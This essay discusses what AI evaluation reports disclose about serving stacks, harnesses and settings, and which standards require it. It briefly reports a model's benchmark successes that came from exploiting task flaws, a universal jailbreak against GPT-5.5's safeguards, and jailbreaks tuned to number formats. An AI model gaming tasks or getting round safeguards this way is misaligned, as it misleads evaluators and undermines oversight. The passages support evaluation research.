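Some entries look complete but omit details that readers need. Epoch AI runs each model at its API's default temperature, which is a sensible way to reproduce what customers get, but later readers also need the number because the provider can change the default. An entry that said only "OpenAI API" would also be too vague, because the choice of API can affect scores. Epoch AI uses the Chat Completions API for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API.

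Outsiders often cannot fill the remaining gaps afterwards. According to Epoch AI, methods for detecting quantization, and possibly deployment bugs, need a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's engine, and access to settings such as the random seed. Outsiders cannot make a local copy of a closed model, and the engine is often one of the things they are trying to identify. The statistical tests described earlier need less information but do not identify the cause of a difference.

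Some details are also lost if nobody saves them at the time. For example, a router may return the provider's name with each answer, and an evaluator who kept only the answer may be unable to look up the name a year later.

### A published record and what it leaves out

Artificial Analysis publishes an unusually detailed record of the three reference deployments in its Endpoint Accuracy Index. All three run on eight NVIDIA B200 chips with the SGLang engine and CUDA 13.0, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its chips.

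| Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang version | 0.5.12 | 0.5.13 | 0.5.13.post1 |
| Label of the container image | deepseek-v4-blackwell | latest | v0.5.13.post1 |
| Precision of the model | 4-bit weights in part of the network, FP8 elsewhere | FP8 | MXFP4 in part of the network, BF16 elsewhere |
| Precision of stored attention values | FP8 | FP8 | BF16 |
| Parser for reasoning | deepseek-v4 | glm45 | gpt-oss |
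| Parser for tool calls | deepseekv4 | glm47 | gpt-oss |

The record includes details that few reports mention, such as the tool-call parser. But somebody who wanted to repeat a reference run exactly would still need several facts:

- **The exact container.** The label "latest" points to whatever image the SGLang developers published most recently, so the same command will install different software later. The version number narrows the choice, but only a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, identifies one image for certain.
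- **The exact model files.** The record names each model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but not the revision. Developers can replace files there under the same name, as Moonshot AI did when it corrected Kimi K2's chat template.
- **The remaining launch options.** Artificial Analysis lists only the "key" ones. The list does not show how the engine divided the model among the eight chips or how many requests it processed at once, and both can affect rounding.
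- **The details of the test.** The methodology gives a rule for the temperature (the developer's recommendation, or 0.6 for reasoning models without one) instead of a value for each model. It also does not identify the selected questions or the model that graded the answers.

These omissions matter most to someone trying to reproduce the model's output word for word. A competent engineer could probably check whether a reference score is roughly right without the container digest or the number of simultaneous requests. The selected questions are harder to do without, because Artificial Analysis chose more of the difficult ones, so a new sample from the same benchmarks would give a higher score.

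The record describes only the reference. An endpoint's result comes with a date, the number of repeats and a note on any problems, but its engine and chips are usually unknown. An outsider could therefore rebuild the reference fairly closely, but not most of the commercial services that the index compares with it.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

For closed models, OpenAI's recommendations focus on what happens above the endpoint. OpenAI recommends that third-party reports on agents give details including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, subject to security and confidentiality. The list omits the host, inference engine, number format and chips, although OpenAI's glossary defines a configuration broadly, as the exact system and conditions of the test.

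The examples OpenAI cites show why evaluators pay so much attention to these upper layers. METR names the small set of harnesses it uses to estimate time horizons. It also reported that its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once it excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Rounding errors on a different chip would be very unlikely to have such a large effect.

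While testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different requests. They then used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that preserved the attack from one turn to the next. A report that gave only the wording of the jailbreak would have left out part of what made it effective. Reports on refusals should also cover the lower layers of the stack in more detail than OpenAI's list does, because numerical precision and the inference engine can change which requests a model answers.

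Developers' own reports sometimes disclose details of the test setup too. Anthropic's system card, for example, labels its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 results separately. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its test infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% on the full set (if it failed all 23 missing problems) to 71.4% (if it solved them all).

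Epoch AI discloses more than most about the tests it runs. For most of its benchmarks, readers can open a log of each run that shows every exchange with the model, how each answer was scored and how many tokens it took. The published test code is "extremely close" to the code that produced the results, and Epoch AI plans to start giving the exact revision used for each run. However, the logs can't include details that closed providers keep private, and Epoch AI warns that its data "may not always generalize to other contexts or use cases".

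### Which rules require stack details

Published guidance and shared data formats mostly recommend stack details or leave room for them.

| Document or format | Status | Treatment of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of voluntary guidance | Cannot require anything, but has a section on analysing and reporting results |
| NIST draft on model and data documentation | Proposal for a formal standard | Lists fields that "should or could" go into public documents |
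| NAAIMES | Voluntary best practice | Recommends the model version, provider, known serving details, settings and safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code for meeting legal duties | Requires signatories' evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility |
| Every Eval Ever | Shared data format | Has a place for the API or engine, but allows blanks |
| Evaluation Cards | Public display of results | Flags a missing temperature or output limit, without a penalty |
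| Hugging Face evaluation results | Shared data format | Requires only the dataset, task and score |

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft for technical staff who test models, but hopes it will also help people who read the results. In July, NAAIMES still cited the draft and referred readers to it for details on settings and prompts. NIST intends to submit a separate draft, on documentation, to a standards organisation, which may change it before adopting it.

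NAAIMES comes closest to recommending that evaluators report the whole stack. It says they should document the provider and "any known serving details", and it mentions that context length and quantization differ between providers. An evaluator who doesn't know the engine or chips can follow this advice fully without reporting them. That is fair to evaluators, who can't report what a provider hides, but it puts no pressure on providers to disclose more.

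The EU Code has more force for the companies that sign it. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that a result holds in real conditions as well as in the test, so a developer who tests on a research cluster should have some reason to think the public servers behave the same way. Reproducibility can be read more or less strictly. Getting the same transcript again may require the same chip and engine version, but reaching the same conclusion about a risk may not, if the result is well clear of any threshold.

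The data formats allow missing information because their designers want people to use them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records to avoid losing valuable data. Hugging Face's format is even simpler. An example entry in a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards, contains a score of 96.8 on GSM8K, a date and the note "8-shot CoT", meaning the prompt contained eight worked examples. Such an entry does not show whether the score came from an H100 running vLLM or a laptop running Ollama.

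Stricter formats could reduce the number of blank fields, but evaluators could also submit fewer records. A compromise would be to accept "unknown" as an answer but reject an empty field. Evaluators would then at least have to consider the question, and readers could tell whether the engine was hidden from the evaluator or the evaluator forgot to report it.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

A provider that has found a way to run a model at half the usual cost has good reason to keep its kernel code and scheduling methods from competitors. That reason hardly applies to output limits or context windows, which customers can discover by sending long requests. Some providers already publish the numerical precision they use, so they evidently do not regard it as a secret.

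A company can share truly sensitive details with evaluators in confidence. OpenAI gives evaluators access to its models' reasoning traces when they need them to assess deception, and METR and Apollo Research have used this access since GPT-5. Similar agreements could cover inference engines, numerical precision and chips. The evaluator could then publish a short statement that the tested endpoint used the same stack as the public service, or describe in general terms how it differed. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, who relies on the company for access.

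A provider could disclose even less by publishing a fingerprint, a random label for each configuration that would tell customers when the engine had changed but nothing else about it. Separate labels for each group of servers would also help to find rare faults. Suppose 0.8% of requests reach a faulty group on which a model answers 20% of questions correctly instead of 70%. In a test of 10,000 questions, the average falls by 0.4 points, which is easy to miss. But about 80 answers carry the faulty group's label, and about 16 of them are correct, compared with about 56 for a healthy group. The method depends on the provider changing the label whenever it changes the stack, and a fault the provider doesn't know about may span several labels or affect only some of the servers under one label.

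Security is a stronger reason to withhold some fields than others. Attackers who know the exact release of an engine can look up its known weaknesses. A provider could deal with this by publishing the version after moving to a newer one, much as Anthropic described its compiler fault in detail after correcting it. Keeping the number format secret gives less protection, because an attacker with an open-weight model can prepare jailbreaks for several formats and try each on the endpoint.

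Complete logs can also leak test questions, which developers might then include in training data by accident. Epoch AI makes visitors prove they are human before opening its logs. For FrontierMath, it shows the model's work only on ten public problems. Evaluators with private questions can still publish a numbered list showing which questions the model got right or wrong, without the text. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting scores for individual questions because these scores allow paired comparisons.

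The work of reporting configurations is a serious problem for small organisations. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists demand a lot of effort, that different teams duplicate the work, and that people have historically not adopted this kind of documentation widely. NAAIMES does not specify which of its recommendations evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Software can do much of the recording. According to IBM Research, a converter already turns the output of three common test programs into the Every Eval Ever format. An engine could similarly log its version and launch options every time it starts, but a converter cannot recover settings that were never logged.

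Evaluators who can record only a few things by hand should start with those that have changed scores the most, such as the harness, chat template, output limit, reasoning effort and decoding settings. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. How an operator splits a model across chips is a lower priority unless somebody needs an exact rerun.

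Rapid change is more a reason to date a disclosed configuration than to withhold it. A provider may replace its engine a week after a test, but "vLLM 0.10.2 on 3 March" remains a true description of what the evaluator tested. Artificial Analysis dates each endpoint's result for this reason. A customer reading the report in June cannot tell from the date alone whether the result still applies. If the provider also returns fingerprints, the customer can send one request and compare its fingerprint with the one in the report.
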